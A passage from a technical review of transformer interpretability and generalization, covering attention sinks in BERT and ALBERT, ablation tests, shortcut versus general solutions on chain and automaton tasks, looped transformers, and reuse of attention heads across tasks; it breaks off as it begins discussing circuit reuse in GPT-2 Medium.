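BERT had attention sinks long before the term existed. In the studies that Su and colleagues review, its heads often put more than half of their attention on punctuation or on the markers that BERT adds at the start of a text and between sentences. In models that write text one token at a time, the sink is usually the first token because every later token can attend to it. That reason doesn't apply to BERT, where all tokens can attend to each other, but the chain inputs in Zhang and colleagues' original code do begin with a start marker. If the later study kept that marker and counted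 it as part of the first clause, it would be an obvious candidate for the single token.

A sink would also explain why BERT's pattern appears mainly in the later layers. BERT can solve the practised part of the chain with as few as two layers if it has enough heads, so a six-layer version may finish before its last layers. Because each layer has its own weights, those last layers can learn to do nothing. ALBERT can't set aside a layer for this because the same weights also have to do the work in earlier passes. Weight sharing could then explain the difference between the networks, and neither pattern would have to indicate a shortcut.

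Researchers disagree about whether sinks are always idle. Zhang and colleagues saw the same kind of pattern in pre-trained BERT and called it broadcasting, because they thought the markers were passing information to the other tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes a similar disagreement in recent work on models that process both images and text. Some studies treat the sink as a way of doing nothing, but according to a newer one, it holds information about the whole input. A token that has collected information from an entire chain in early layers could be very useful in later layers.

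### What an intervention would show

Ablation, which means disabling or replacing a component, could distinguish between these explanations. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two common versions. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many inputs. Mean ablation is the better choice here because an idle head may still add the same vector for every input, and later parts of the network may have adapted to it. Setting that vector to zero could reduce accuracy even though the head carries no information about the chain.

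A more specific test changes only the value vector that the head reads from the single token. A researcher could run BERT on two chains that differ in one respect and transfer that vector from one to the other. The predicted effects on the values BERT normally gets right are:

| Role of the single token | Mean ablation of the head | Value vector from a chain with the other starting value | Value vector from a chain with a different number of swaps |
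|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | No change | No change | No change |
| Supplies the starting value | Accuracy falls toward 50% | Answers flip | No change |
| Broadcasts a summary of the chain | Accuracy falls | Answers flip if the summary includes the starting value | Answers change if the summary includes the swaps |

These predictions assume that BERT has no second copy of the same information. If earlier layers have already passed the starting value to every token, disabling a later head may change nothing.

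Researchers also need to check that an intervention has changed the attention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), a study of language models, first verifies that 16–24% of the attention has moved, then tests whether behaviour has changed as predicted. The choice of target matters too. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the first token in an image generator was the strongest sink less than 0.1% of the time. Intervening on the first token didn't reduce image quality, but neither did intervening on the real sinks.

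The corresponding test for ALBERT blocks attention between two neighbouring clauses of the chain in every layer. If the network follows the chain, blocking attention from the clause for *c* to the clause for *b* should leave the values of *a* and *b* intact but damage those of *c* and every later variable.

Even if BERT reads the starting value, that wouldn't make its solution a shortcut, because a general procedure needs that value too. A shortcut and a general procedure differ in how they handle the swaps. The strongest evidence so far that BERT learned a shortcut is its failure on longer chains, and the attention patterns add little to that.

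### Attention as explanation

Before these experiments, *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) had tested whether attention weights show which words a language model relies on. The weights often didn't correlate with measures of how sensitive the prediction was to each word, and very different weights could give equivalent predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. They proposed four tests:

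- Replace the learned weights with equal ones, to see whether the task needs attention at all.
- Retrain the model with different random seeds, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
- Freeze the attention weights from a trained model and use them in a simpler one, to see whether they are useful outside the original.
- Train a complete model to give the same predictions with different attention.

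The alternative weights did badly in the frozen-weights test, even when they gave the same predictions in the original model. The learned weights must therefore have captured something about the task that the alternatives hadn't. Like mimicking, this test puts an attention pattern into another network and measures whether it helps.

Another reply was that attention is the wrong tool for finding out which input words matter. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues for using saliency methods instead, because they were designed to measure this. Saliency methods would help to show whether BERT's answers depend on the single token, but they wouldn't show whether ALBERT uses a loop, because a loop and a shortcut can depend on the same words.

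Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied a problem closer to the chain task. Their small transformers learned to continue strings of nested brackets, such as "([ ]". A person would look for the last bracket still open, so an easily interpretable network would attend mainly to that bracket. Networks with at least 97% accuracy had a wide variety of attention patterns, most of which weren't focused on that bracket.

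This is because matching brackets have no effect on what may come next, so a network can let their contributions cancel out. In "([ ]", the square brackets can cancel, leaving only the open round bracket to affect the prediction. Wen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the first layer, a two-layer network can work perfectly this way on strings of any length, even if it attends equally to every token. When they trained networks to make matching brackets cancel more completely, the networks did better on longer strings.

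By analogy, a network could solve chains of any length without obviously attending to the preceding clause, so the lack of that pattern in BERT doesn't prove that BERT learned a shortcut. Kadem and Zheng distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which correctly predict what happens when someone changes the network. ALBERT's pattern is plausible because a person would solve the chain the same way, but whether it is faithful hasn't been tested.

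### The contrast with vision transformers

Redman and colleagues contrast ALBERT's stable patterns with those of image transformers, whose attention spreads out as they learn new classes. The evidence comes from Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Preserving Locality in Vision Transformers for Class Incremental Learning*. An image transformer divides a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. They measured how far away each patch looks, on average, with

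$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\|\delta_{ij}\|$$

where *N* is the number of patches, $A_{ij}$ is the attention from patch *i* to patch *j*, and $\|\delta_{ij}\|$ is the distance between them. A patch that gives half its attention to itself and half to a patch four steps away contributes 2.

As the network learned more classes from CIFAR-100, this distance increased in most layers, especially the deep ones. It was always higher than in a network trained on all the classes at once. Zheng and colleagues think that nearby details are useful for many classes, so a network that attends less to them forgets more and has less to reuse.

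They tested this by building a preference for nearby patches into the attention layers. When the network learned ten classes at a time, its final accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 63.1% to 65.3% and its forgetting fell from 12.5 to 11.2 points. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 62.0%, but forgetting increased from 14.4 to 16.2 points. More local attention seems to improve accuracy, but not always by reducing forgetting.

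The contrast with ALBERT is less direct than it seems. For images, "local" refers to distance within the picture, while for text it most likely refers to the previous link in a chain, which may be far away in the text. The tasks also change differently, because new image classes may require new features, while the new vocabularies keep the same structure.

Zheng and colleagues also compared their network with one trained on all the classes together, which let them separate the effect of learning in sequence from the effect of having more classes. The ALBERT analysis has no such control. ALBERT attended more strongly to the preceding clause after training on the second vocabulary, but by then it had also trained for twice as long. Training another ALBERT on the first vocabulary alone for 200 epochs would show whether the second task strengthened the pattern or whether longer training was enough.

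## Why a network learns a shortcut or a general procedure

BERT and ALBERT were trained on the same chains but seem to have learned different solutions. Training only reduces the error on the training examples, so if a shortcut and a general procedure both fit those examples, what the network learns depends on which one training reaches first. The architecture, the starting weights and the data can all affect which one that is.

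### Counting minus signs

In the original chain task by Zhang and colleagues, a network can work out the last variable's value by counting minus signs instead of following the chain. That variable is also easy to spot because its letter occurs only once in the input, while every other letter occurs twice.

When BERT and ALBERT trained on all twelve variables, both succeeded early on the last one, but at the same time each lost accuracy on a variable it had already learned (the fourth for BERT and the third for ALBERT). Accuracy on the last variable later fell too, then rose again along with the rest of the chain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the networks were abandoning the shortcut for a solution that worked on every variable.

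An experiment measured the harm by comparing networks trained on the first five variables with networks trained on the first five plus the twelfth. The second group had strictly more information but did worse on the variables between the fifth and the twelfth. BERT lost accuracy on the sixth variable and ALBERT on the seventh.

The evidence that the networks were counting is indirect, since it comes mainly from the order in which they learned the variables. A direct test would use inputs where counting fails. For example, "a = 1; b = −a; c = −a" has two minus signs, so counting them gives 1 for *c*, but the right answer is −1.

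This shortcut differs from the one Redman and colleagues inferred from BERT's attention to a single token, since counting every swap would probably have given their networks the wrong value. ALBERT also learned the original counting shortcut, so weight sharing doesn't always prevent a network from learning shortcuts.

### Solutions with fewer layers than steps

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, explain why transformers have such solutions available. They study processes with a fixed set of states, in which each new state depends only on the previous state and the current input:

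$$q_t=\delta(q_{t-1},\sigma_t)$$

In a chain of swaps, for example, the state is the current value and the input is the instruction. The obvious method uses one layer per step. Liu and colleagues call any solution whose depth grows more slowly than the number of steps a shortcut, even if it is always right.

Their four main theorems say roughly this:

- A transformer can reproduce any such process with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps. It merges neighbouring instructions into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. Eight instructions take three rounds, and a thousand take about ten.
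- For "solvable" processes, the depth depends on the number of states but not on the number of steps. These processes can be built from counters that wrap around and memory cells that can be overwritten. The six moves of the triangle form a solvable process.
- For moves left and right along a line with a wall at each end, two layers are enough, however long the line is.
- For processes that are not solvable, such as tracking every possible rearrangement of five objects, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size works at all lengths, unless two classes of circuits that are believed to differ are actually the same.

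Merging instructions would explain why Zhang and colleagues' networks needed a depth that grew more slowly than the chain's length. However, the theorems assume that the instructions arrive in order, while the chain task shuffles them, so they don't match the task exactly.

The theorems show only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 processes, using sequences of 100 steps. For every process, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy, though training was unstable and many runs did worse.

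### A two-state counter in one layer

The simplest case is a switch that starts at 0. An input of 1 flips it and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the states are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.

One transformer layer can produce all five states at once. At position 5, an attention head gives each input a weight of 1/5, so its output is the average, 3/5. Multiplying this average by the position, 5, gives the number of ones, 3. The feed-forward network then outputs 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even.

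That last step is where the solution can break. A network of ReLU units can build the required zigzag from straight pieces. For counts up to 4, one formula that works is

$$f(n)=n-2\max(0,n-1)+2\max(0,n-2)-2\max(0,n-3)$$

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **f(n)** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

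The formula is exact up to 4. Each bend in the zigzag needs its own unit, and after the last bend the line continues downward. If the network treats any output below 1/2 as 0, it classifies every count above 4 as even and is right about half the time. With more units, the formula would be exact up to a higher count but would still fail beyond it.

The networks that Liu and colleagues trained failed in a similar way. Zeros and ones were equally likely in training, so a sequence of 100 inputs almost never contained more than 65 ones. Accuracy fell when the test sequences had a different share of ones, and it was lower for counts that were rare in training. It also dropped sharply on longer sequences. Randomly shifting the positions during training, so that the network was trained on all the position numbers used in the test, helped but didn't solve the problem.

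An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates its state one input at a time, remained perfect in these tests. So did a transformer that had a built-in bias toward recent tokens and wrote out each state before computing the next, so that each new state required only one simple step from the last.

### Weight sharing

A transformer that shares weights across layers applies the same computation repeatedly, somewhat as an LSTM does. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this sharing with invented facts that link one entity to another. Small transformers learned the individual facts and answered questions that chained two of them together. The test was whether they could also chain facts that had never appeared in a chain during training.

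A looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers repeatedly, learned to do this with a four-layer block run twice. Ordinary transformers with four and eight layers both failed completely, even though the eight-layer one used as much computation as the looped network. The eight-layer network could often find the entity in the middle of the chain but couldn't take the second step.

Kohli and colleagues argue that training does not push an ordinary network to store a fact in its later layers if that fact was never used as a second step. In a looped network, the same layers perform both steps, so a fact learned for one is available for the other. However, the looped network succeeded on unfamiliar combinations only thousands of epochs after it had memorized the training examples.

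Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, studied networks that report the running result of a sequence of moves. Ordinary transformers learned to combine moves in parallel, while looped ones worked through the sequence at a steady speed. That speed was close to the minimum that training required:

$$v\approx\frac{\text{length of the training sequences}}{\text{number of passes in training}}$$

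The networks advanced one position per pass when they had one pass per position, and four positions per pass when they had a quarter as many passes. Weight sharing therefore changed the kind of solution that training produced, although a looped network could also have learned the parallel method.

It didn't make the solution reliably general. In another experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained 64 looped networks to perfect accuracy on the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0% to 100%. Even among networks that differed only in their random seed, it ranged from 10% to 95%.

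### When longer inputs mislead

Success on longer inputs is the usual evidence for a general procedure, but a shortcut can sometimes succeed too. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained two types of looped network on calculations of the form

$$s_k=(s_{k-1}x_k+1)\bmod M$$

One type handled longer calculations than those in training for all five composite values of *M*, but for only one of the three primes. Composite values allow a network to discard information. If *M* is 50 and a step multiplies by 10 and adds 1, previous values of 3 and 8 both give 31, so the network doesn't need to keep track of which one it had. When *M* is prime, only a multiplier of 0 merges different values. With *M* = 50, a network could get longer calculations right even though most of the early intermediate values were hard to detect inside it.

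A general procedure can also fail on longer inputs. Liang and colleagues studied a looped network that had learned to follow chains of facts. On inputs of length 30, it got only 5.5% of the steps they examined right. When they replaced its internal state with the one from a matching input of length 20, accuracy on those steps rose to 83.6%. The network still had a working rule for taking the next step, but the state it applied the rule to had degraded on long inputs.

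BERT's failure on the fifth value is harder to explain this way, because that value was only one link beyond its training. But a network's failure at some length beyond its training doesn't by itself show that it learned a shortcut.

### Parameter count

Redman and colleagues conclude that parameter count is unlikely to explain ALBERT's advantage. ALBERT has far fewer parameters than BERT, and a smaller network might be expected to learn a simpler, more general rule. To test this, Zhang and colleagues built a "thin" BERT with separate weights in each layer. They cut the length of its token vectors from 768 to 96, which gave it about as many parameters in total as ALBERT. It couldn't learn even the variables it was trained on, and its accuracy on the third variable was still near 50% after 200 epochs.

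The result shows that shrinking BERT isn't enough to make it behave like ALBERT. But the thin network also represented each token with many fewer numbers. If it kept all twelve heads, each head had 8 numbers per token, compared with 64 in the original. And because the thin network never learned the task, the result is weak evidence about which solution a small BERT would tend to learn.

Kohli and colleagues' experiment provides a better control. Their ordinary four-layer network had the same width and number of parameters as the looped one, but it failed. The eight-layer network also failed, so extra computation wasn't enough. Repetition made the difference in this experiment, though it didn't use the chain task.

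### Random depth

Varying the number of passes during training discourages solutions that work only at one depth. This helped ALBERT with longer chains, and Kohli and colleagues tested the method more thoroughly. They trained looped networks on chains of facts, lengthening the chains each time a network mastered the current length. A network whose number of passes varied randomly between 2 and 8 mastered longer chains than any network with a fixed number.

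Much of this advantage disappeared when all the networks trained on the same chains of up to 12 links. With extra passes at test time, the random-depth network and a network trained with a fixed 8 passes could then both handle chains of up to 19 links, while one trained with 6 passes reached only 14. Random depth seems to have helped mainly by making harder chains learnable, and training on those chains then enabled the network to handle even longer ones.

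With extra passes, the correct answer's lead over the closest alternative grows at first and then shrinks, a problem called overthinking. The lead shrank more slowly in the network trained with random depth.

Training a network to give the final answer at every step can impair its ability to combine what it has learned, according to the literature review in *PAR* (2026).

### Pre-training

Pre-trained versions of BERT and ALBERT seem to avoid the counting shortcut. When Zhang and colleagues trained them on all twelve variables, accuracy on the last variable rose no earlier than on the others. The same was true of networks given only the two useful attention patterns through mimicking.

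Zhang and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes the general procedure quicker to learn without removing the shortcut. A pre-trained BERT had already mastered the whole chain by the time one without pre-training had learned the shortcut, which was to count minus signs.

The training data still has to contain enough information. When training covered only the first two variables of an eight-variable chain, even pre-trained BERT failed to generalize to the other six.

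### Varied training data

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, worked out how varied the data must be in a much simpler task. A trigger word appears twice in a sequence, and the network has to repeat the word that followed it the first time, which is the answer. In training, the number of filler words before the first trigger always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. With three filler words in each gap, the triggers are at positions 4 and 9, and the answer is at position 5.

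A network can solve this task by finding the earlier trigger and copying the word after it. An attention head that does this is called an induction head. The network can also learn a positional shortcut, such as "at position 9, copy position 5", which fails when the two gaps differ.

If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with gaps of length $\ell$, the result depends on the ratio

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\,(q_\ell/\ell)}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

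The network learns the general method when *R* is below a certain threshold, and fails on some sequences with unequal gaps when *R* is above a second, somewhat higher threshold. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of different trigger words.

Each gap length strengthens a different positional link, but all of them strengthen the same link between a trigger and the word after it, so varying the gaps weakens the shortcut relative to the general method. Adding more trigger words has the opposite effect because it divides the general signal among them.

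If every gap is 3, *R* is 1. It falls to about .27 if gaps from 3 to 8 are equally common, and to about .19 if gaps from 20 to 25 are. Longer gaps therefore help even when the number of different lengths stays the same, but training on them takes more computation.

The proof covers a one-layer transformer whose input includes the previous token and whose two weight matrices are each trained with one large step. Kawata and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer normally and found the same trend, but with a more gradual transition.

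Varying the tasks in a sequence helps only if it removes the regularity that the shortcut relies on. The three tasks in continual LEGO differed only in their words, so a shortcut tied to the number of values or the length of the chain could work on all of them. Zhang and colleagues list varied chain lengths among the conditions under which BERT handled longer chains, so varying the lengths in the first vocabulary might also make transfer to later ones more reliable.

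### Looped language models

The evidence from larger models is mixed. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparison by Saunshi and colleagues of language models trained on 250 billion tokens. A model that ran 12 layers twice scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems, while an ordinary model with 24 separate layers scored 29.3. But the looped model was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40.

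More sharing didn't bring more improvement. On the word problems, models that repeated 8, 6 or 4 layers to reach the ordinary model's total depth scored 0.9 points lower, 0.5 points higher and 4.5 points lower than it, respectively. All the looped models beat ordinary ones with the same number of distinct layers, though they also used more computation.

Looped models are at a disadvantage in comparisons at equal depth because they have fewer parameters. In the designs compared in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), a looped model has 31% to 61% of the parameters of an ordinary model of the same depth and width. For some larger models, no fair comparison is possible. For example, the Ouro family of looped models has no public counterpart trained in the same way without loops (*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, 2026).

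Adding passes also has limits. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, chose the most sensible continuation of a passage 58.5% of the time with 8 passes, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32. In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), a looped model trained on 100 million words beat an ordinary 48-layer model on a grammar test when both took the same compute to run. But looping didn't clearly reduce the drop in grammatical accuracy from adding images to the training.

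*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports one of the strongest recent results on longer inputs. Its model uses a different kind of repetition, feeding the final state at each token into the computation for the next, so longer inputs get more steps. With eight layers, it could track the state of a switch, and swaps among five objects, far beyond its training lengths, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer did no better than chance. Sharing weights between the model's two main parts is optional, so carrying a state forward may matter more for such tasks than sharing weights.

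### Whether forward transfer needs a general procedure

Forward transfer doesn't seem to require a general procedure. Some of Redman and colleagues' BERT networks showed forward transfer, although BERT generally did poorly on longer chains. Those networks may have reused a shortcut, or parts of a solution, such as a way to match two occurrences of a letter, without a general way to combine those parts.

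Zhang, Hu and colleagues provide evidence that learning part of a procedure first can be enough to make the whole procedure learnable. Their looped networks couldn't learn to track all 120 rearrangements of five objects when they had to learn how pairs of rearrangements combine while also learning to work through a sequence. Networks that learned the combinations first went on to learn the full task, even though the combinations alone are not a procedure for long sequences.

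A general procedure appears to make transfer more reliable. In the same study, most networks trained from scratch failed under certain limits on the number of passes. Training succeeded in all four attempts when it started from a network that had learned the procedure under a different limit, and the network adjusted its speed to the new limit.

Kohli and colleagues' random-depth network needed over 1.3 million updates to master chains of up to four links, but relatively few more to reach 19 links. After it had learned chains of 20 links, as few as 50 updates on chains of 21 raised its accuracy on them above 90%. It probably had some of that accuracy before the 50 updates, since these networks can handle chains somewhat longer than those they trained on. In both studies, the new task was also almost the same as the old one.

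The looped networks of Zhang, Hu and colleagues would allow a cleaner test than BERT and ALBERT of how much a general procedure helps, because networks with the same design but different seeds ranged from very poor to nearly perfect on longer inputs. A researcher could train all of them on a renamed version of their task, and separately on a version with a new rule. If a general procedure helps transfer but isn't necessary for it, the poor generalizers should still learn the renamed task faster than networks starting from scratch, but fall behind the good generalizers when the rule changes.

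## Testing whether two tasks share the same computation

To test whether two tasks share the same computation, researchers can disable the same part of the network on both tasks and see whether performance drops on each. If removing one attention head ruins performance on both, both tasks probably depend on it. This test is more direct than measuring how fast the network learns the second task, which doesn't show what it reused from the first.

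### Head-ablation maps

A head-ablation map records how much each attention head matters for one task. A researcher measures the network's accuracy, disables one head, usually by mean ablation, and measures accuracy again. The drop is that head's entry in the map. Repeating this for every head on two tasks gives two maps, and the average absolute difference between matching entries measures how much the maps differ.

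Suppose a network with four heads has an accuracy of .95 on each of three tasks, and disabling the heads one at a time causes these drops:

| Disabled head | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 1, head 1** | .60 | .50 | .00 |
| **Layer 1, head 2** | .05 | .10 | .55 |
| **Layer 2, head 1** | .40 | .45 | .05 |
| **Layer 2, head 2** | .00 | .05 | .50 |

The difference between A and B is (.10 + .05 + .05 + .05)/4, or about .06. Between A and C it is about .49. Tasks A and B depend mainly on the same two heads, and C depends on the other two.

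The measure can mislead in several ways. If a fourth task lost half as much as A from every head, its difference from A would be .13, twice B's difference from A, even though the heads would have the same relative importance. Correlating the maps would avoid this problem. Heads can also compensate for each other, so that disabling either one alone doesn't lower accuracy and both look unimportant. And a task on which the network already scores near zero has almost no accuracy to lose, so its map is nearly blank whichever heads it uses.

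Disabling other heads also provides a useful comparison. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) identifies heads that seem to look up one grammatical relation, including seven for the relation between an adjective and its noun. For many relations, masking the corresponding heads reduced accuracy. Masking an equal number of random heads, or of look-up heads for other relations, had very little effect. The damage was therefore specific to the heads' function, which masking random heads alone would not have shown.

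A head's attention pattern is a less reliable guide to its function. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) intervenes on heads that attend from verbs to their subjects. On one of the paper's two measures, but not the other, this changed the model's grammatical predictions significantly more than the same intervention on other heads did.

### Learning longer additions from a related task

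Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, used ablation maps to study a kind of transfer between tasks. They trained small transformers, with six layers of six heads each, to add numbers written in reverse. For example, 47 + 85 = 132 becomes 74 + 58 = 231, so the network can write the digits in the order it works out the carries. Networks trained only on additions of up to 16 digits failed on longer ones.

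Other networks trained on the same additions mixed with related tasks of up to 32 digits. One task was to add each pair of digits without carrying, and another was to mark where the carries go. For 74 + 58, with the ones digit written first, the answers are 220 and 011, which add up to 231, or 132 in the usual order. These networks could also add numbers of up to 32 digits, although they had trained only on shorter additions. Subtraction also worked as a related task, as did multiplication by a three-digit number with written steps, at half the lengths.

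The effect also appeared in other kinds of tasks:

| Task practised at short lengths | Longest | Related task or tasks | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a string | 16 | Finding what follows a repeated piece of the string | 32 |
| Reversing a string and switching upper and lower case | 16 | Each operation separately | 32 |
| Tracing a search through a maze, with backtracking | 32 | Finding the shortest path | 64 |

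Each maze task helped with the other. Addition and the combined string operation each had two helper tasks, and the benefit shrank when Cai and colleagues used only one. For addition, practice at adding without carrying helped more than practice at marking the carries.

Seeing longer inputs was not enough to produce transfer. As a control, the researchers mixed addition with a task that had the same format but only required copying the first number, and this produced no transfer to longer additions. Pairing string copying with string reversal also produced no transfer.

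Results varied considerably across five random seeds, even though the data was the same. Accuracy on additions of 17 to 32 digits also rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next within a run. Accuracy stayed low on additions longer than 32 digits, which neither task had included. The networks therefore extended addition to the lengths used in the related task, but they didn't learn a procedure that works for numbers of any length.

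To see whether the tasks shared heads, Cai and colleagues measured the difference between the tasks' ablation maps at successive checkpoints, as well as the difference between their raw attention patterns, summed over all entries. They checked both measures against the generalization gap, the average difference in accuracy between the two tasks across input lengths.

| Task pairs | Difference in ablation maps | Difference in attention patterns |
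|---|---|---|
| Related arithmetic tasks | Follows the gap | Follows the gap |
| Related string tasks | Follows the gap | Doesn't follow the gap |
| Addition and copying the first number | Doesn't follow the gap | Doesn't follow the gap |

On the string tasks, attention patterns would have been a poor guide to which computations the network shared, because one head can do the same job at different positions. For example, a head that fetches the next character has to attend to different places when copying a string and when reversing it. Two tasks can also have nearly identical patterns in heads that neither of them needs. The cosine that Redman and colleagues used to compare attention patterns has both problems.

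The evidence from the ablation maps is only a correlation, and part of it could result simply from the network getting better at addition. Cai and colleagues don't specify the input lengths for the maps. If the maps included long inputs, ablating heads would barely lower the accuracy of a network that already failed on long additions. Its addition map would then be nearly blank and would differ from the other task's map. As addition improved, the maps would become more alike even if the network had used the same heads all along. Maps based only on short inputs, where the network succeeds at both tasks, would rule this out.

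These networks also learned the tasks jointly, so every update had to suit a mixture of the two, which favours solutions that serve both. In sequential training, nothing during the first task favours solutions that also suit the second, and training on the second can overwrite what the network learned from the first.

Cai and colleagues also ran one sequential test, fine-tuning versions of SmolLM, a language model with 360 million parameters, saved at different points in its pre-training. The later versions generalized better to longer additions and larger mazes. The maze tokens were new to the model, so it couldn't have memorized anything about them. This is evidence of forward transfer from ordinary text, but the researchers didn't test which heads were responsible.

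### Brackets before English

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) tested attention heads across a sequence of two tasks. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on strings of brackets for 500 steps, then on web text for 10,000 steps. In the main experiments, strings with 64 kinds of bracket helped most, although 128 kinds worked better in a later test. Every opening bracket had a matching closing one, but the pairs could cross, as in "([)]". English also has long-range links, such as between a subject and a distant verb.

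A lower loss here means better prediction of new web text:

| First 500 steps | Loss after training on web text |
|---|---|
| None | 3.780 |
| Brackets that may cross | 3.741 |
| Other web text | 3.754 |
| Random numbers | 3.798 |
| Random binary digits | 3.810 |

The improvement from brackets is small but consistent, with lower loss on 99.8% of the test documents. A billion-parameter model that started with brackets needed 33% fewer training tokens in total to reach the same loss.

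Other web text gave two thirds of the improvement that brackets did. This is much more than 500 additional steps would normally achieve. A likely reason is that the learning rate restarted between the stages. The restart can't explain the whole improvement, because random strings had the same schedule and made the final model worse. Hu and colleagues also generated strings that matched the brackets' frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples but didn't follow the rule. These worked less well than real brackets, so the rule itself contributed to the improvement.

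Bracket training helped most at a certain number of steps, which differed for each formal language, and training beyond that point made the model worse at learning English. Training on strings that repeated themselves exactly, such as "123123", didn't reduce the loss at any training length.

To test for reuse, Hu and colleagues looked, just after the bracket stage, for the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets. They then trained the complete network on web text. After this training, they kept only the selected half active and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. This network predicted text and judged grammar better than networks that kept a random half or the unselected half. It was still worse than the complete network, so some of the other heads also contributed to its performance on English.

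The heads that mattered for brackets therefore stayed important for English, but the test doesn't show that bracket training made them important. Some layers may matter more than others in any network of this design, and the selection may have favoured heads in those layers. To check, a researcher could train a network on English alone, starting from the same random weights, and then test the same half of the heads.

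Reuse of these heads also can't easily explain the whole benefit. Training on brackets first improved the complete network's judgements about both word forms and sentence structure, but keeping only the selected heads hurt the judgements about word forms more.

### Transplanting part of a network

Copying part of a trained network into a new one tests more directly whether that part causes the gain. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, using small transformers with two layers and four attention heads per layer. They trained the networks on procedural data, which is generated by a simple algorithm, such as one that repeats a sequence. They then copied all the weights, only the attention weights or only the feed-forward weights into a new network and trained the whole network on another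 task.

One such task tested recall. The network received 30 marker-value pairs and then had to give the value for one of the markers. A network that had first learned to repeat sequences reached only 18.8% accuracy on this task when it kept all its weights, but 99.0% when only the attention weights were carried over. The first task had taught the attention layers something very useful, but the old feed-forward weights kept the network from benefiting. The usual comparison with training from scratch would have suggested little forward transfer.

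*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), a longer follow-up, also includes results for random starting weights. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over ten seeds. One source task was to remove repeated items from a list. The other was to predict the next state of a cellular automaton, a row of zeros and ones that changes according to a fixed rule.

| Copied weights | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
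|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| All, from removing repeats | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Attention, from removing repeats | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| All, from the automaton | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Feed-forward, from the automaton | 8.7 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 77.1 |
| Attention from removing repeats, feed-forward from the automaton | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

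Attention weights had the advantage except on reversed addition, where the automaton's full weights helped most. The automaton's feed-forward weights alone gave 70.5% accuracy, slightly below a random start, though results varied widely between seeds. But adding them to the attention weights from removing repeats raised accuracy from 54.4% to 82.9%. A component's effect can therefore depend on the rest of the network.

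Several controls test simpler explanations. The benefit disappeared when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order of tokens in the procedural data. Shuffling the learned weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement, sharply reduced accuracy on recall and addition. Shinnick and colleagues found that some of the benefit remained on sorting and language modelling after this shuffling, so weight sizes alone explain part of the gain on those tasks. Encouraging sharper attention during ordinary training didn't reproduce the benefit, but transferring only the attention heads with the sharpest patterns worked at least as well as transferring all of them.

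In larger models, which layers were most useful to copy depended on the data. Copying the attention layers worked best for code without comments, and copying the feed-forward layers worked best for English. Models that learned from documented code or from mathematics written in words generally did best with both sets of layers. One model that started with all the procedural weights needed 55% as much web text to match a model without them, and 42% when it started with only the feed-forward weights.

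*Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) finds a similar pattern in chemistry. Transferring only the attention weights generally kept most of the benefit of procedural pretraining, whereas transferring only the feed-forward weights lost most of it and could do harm. For one kind of procedural data, neither component was enough alone. Too much procedural training reduced the benefit, but the benefit shrank more slowly when only the attention weights were transferred.

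These experiments show that particular learned weights cause later gains, but the final network may not perform the old computation, because the copied weights can keep changing during training on the new task. A researcher could test whether it does by disabling the copied heads after training, as Hu and colleagues did with the heads they hadn't selected.

### Shared heads in a trained language model

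Another approach is to compare how a trained language model solves two different tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) did this with GPT-2 Medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. One task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". The other was to name the colour of one of three objects in a list.

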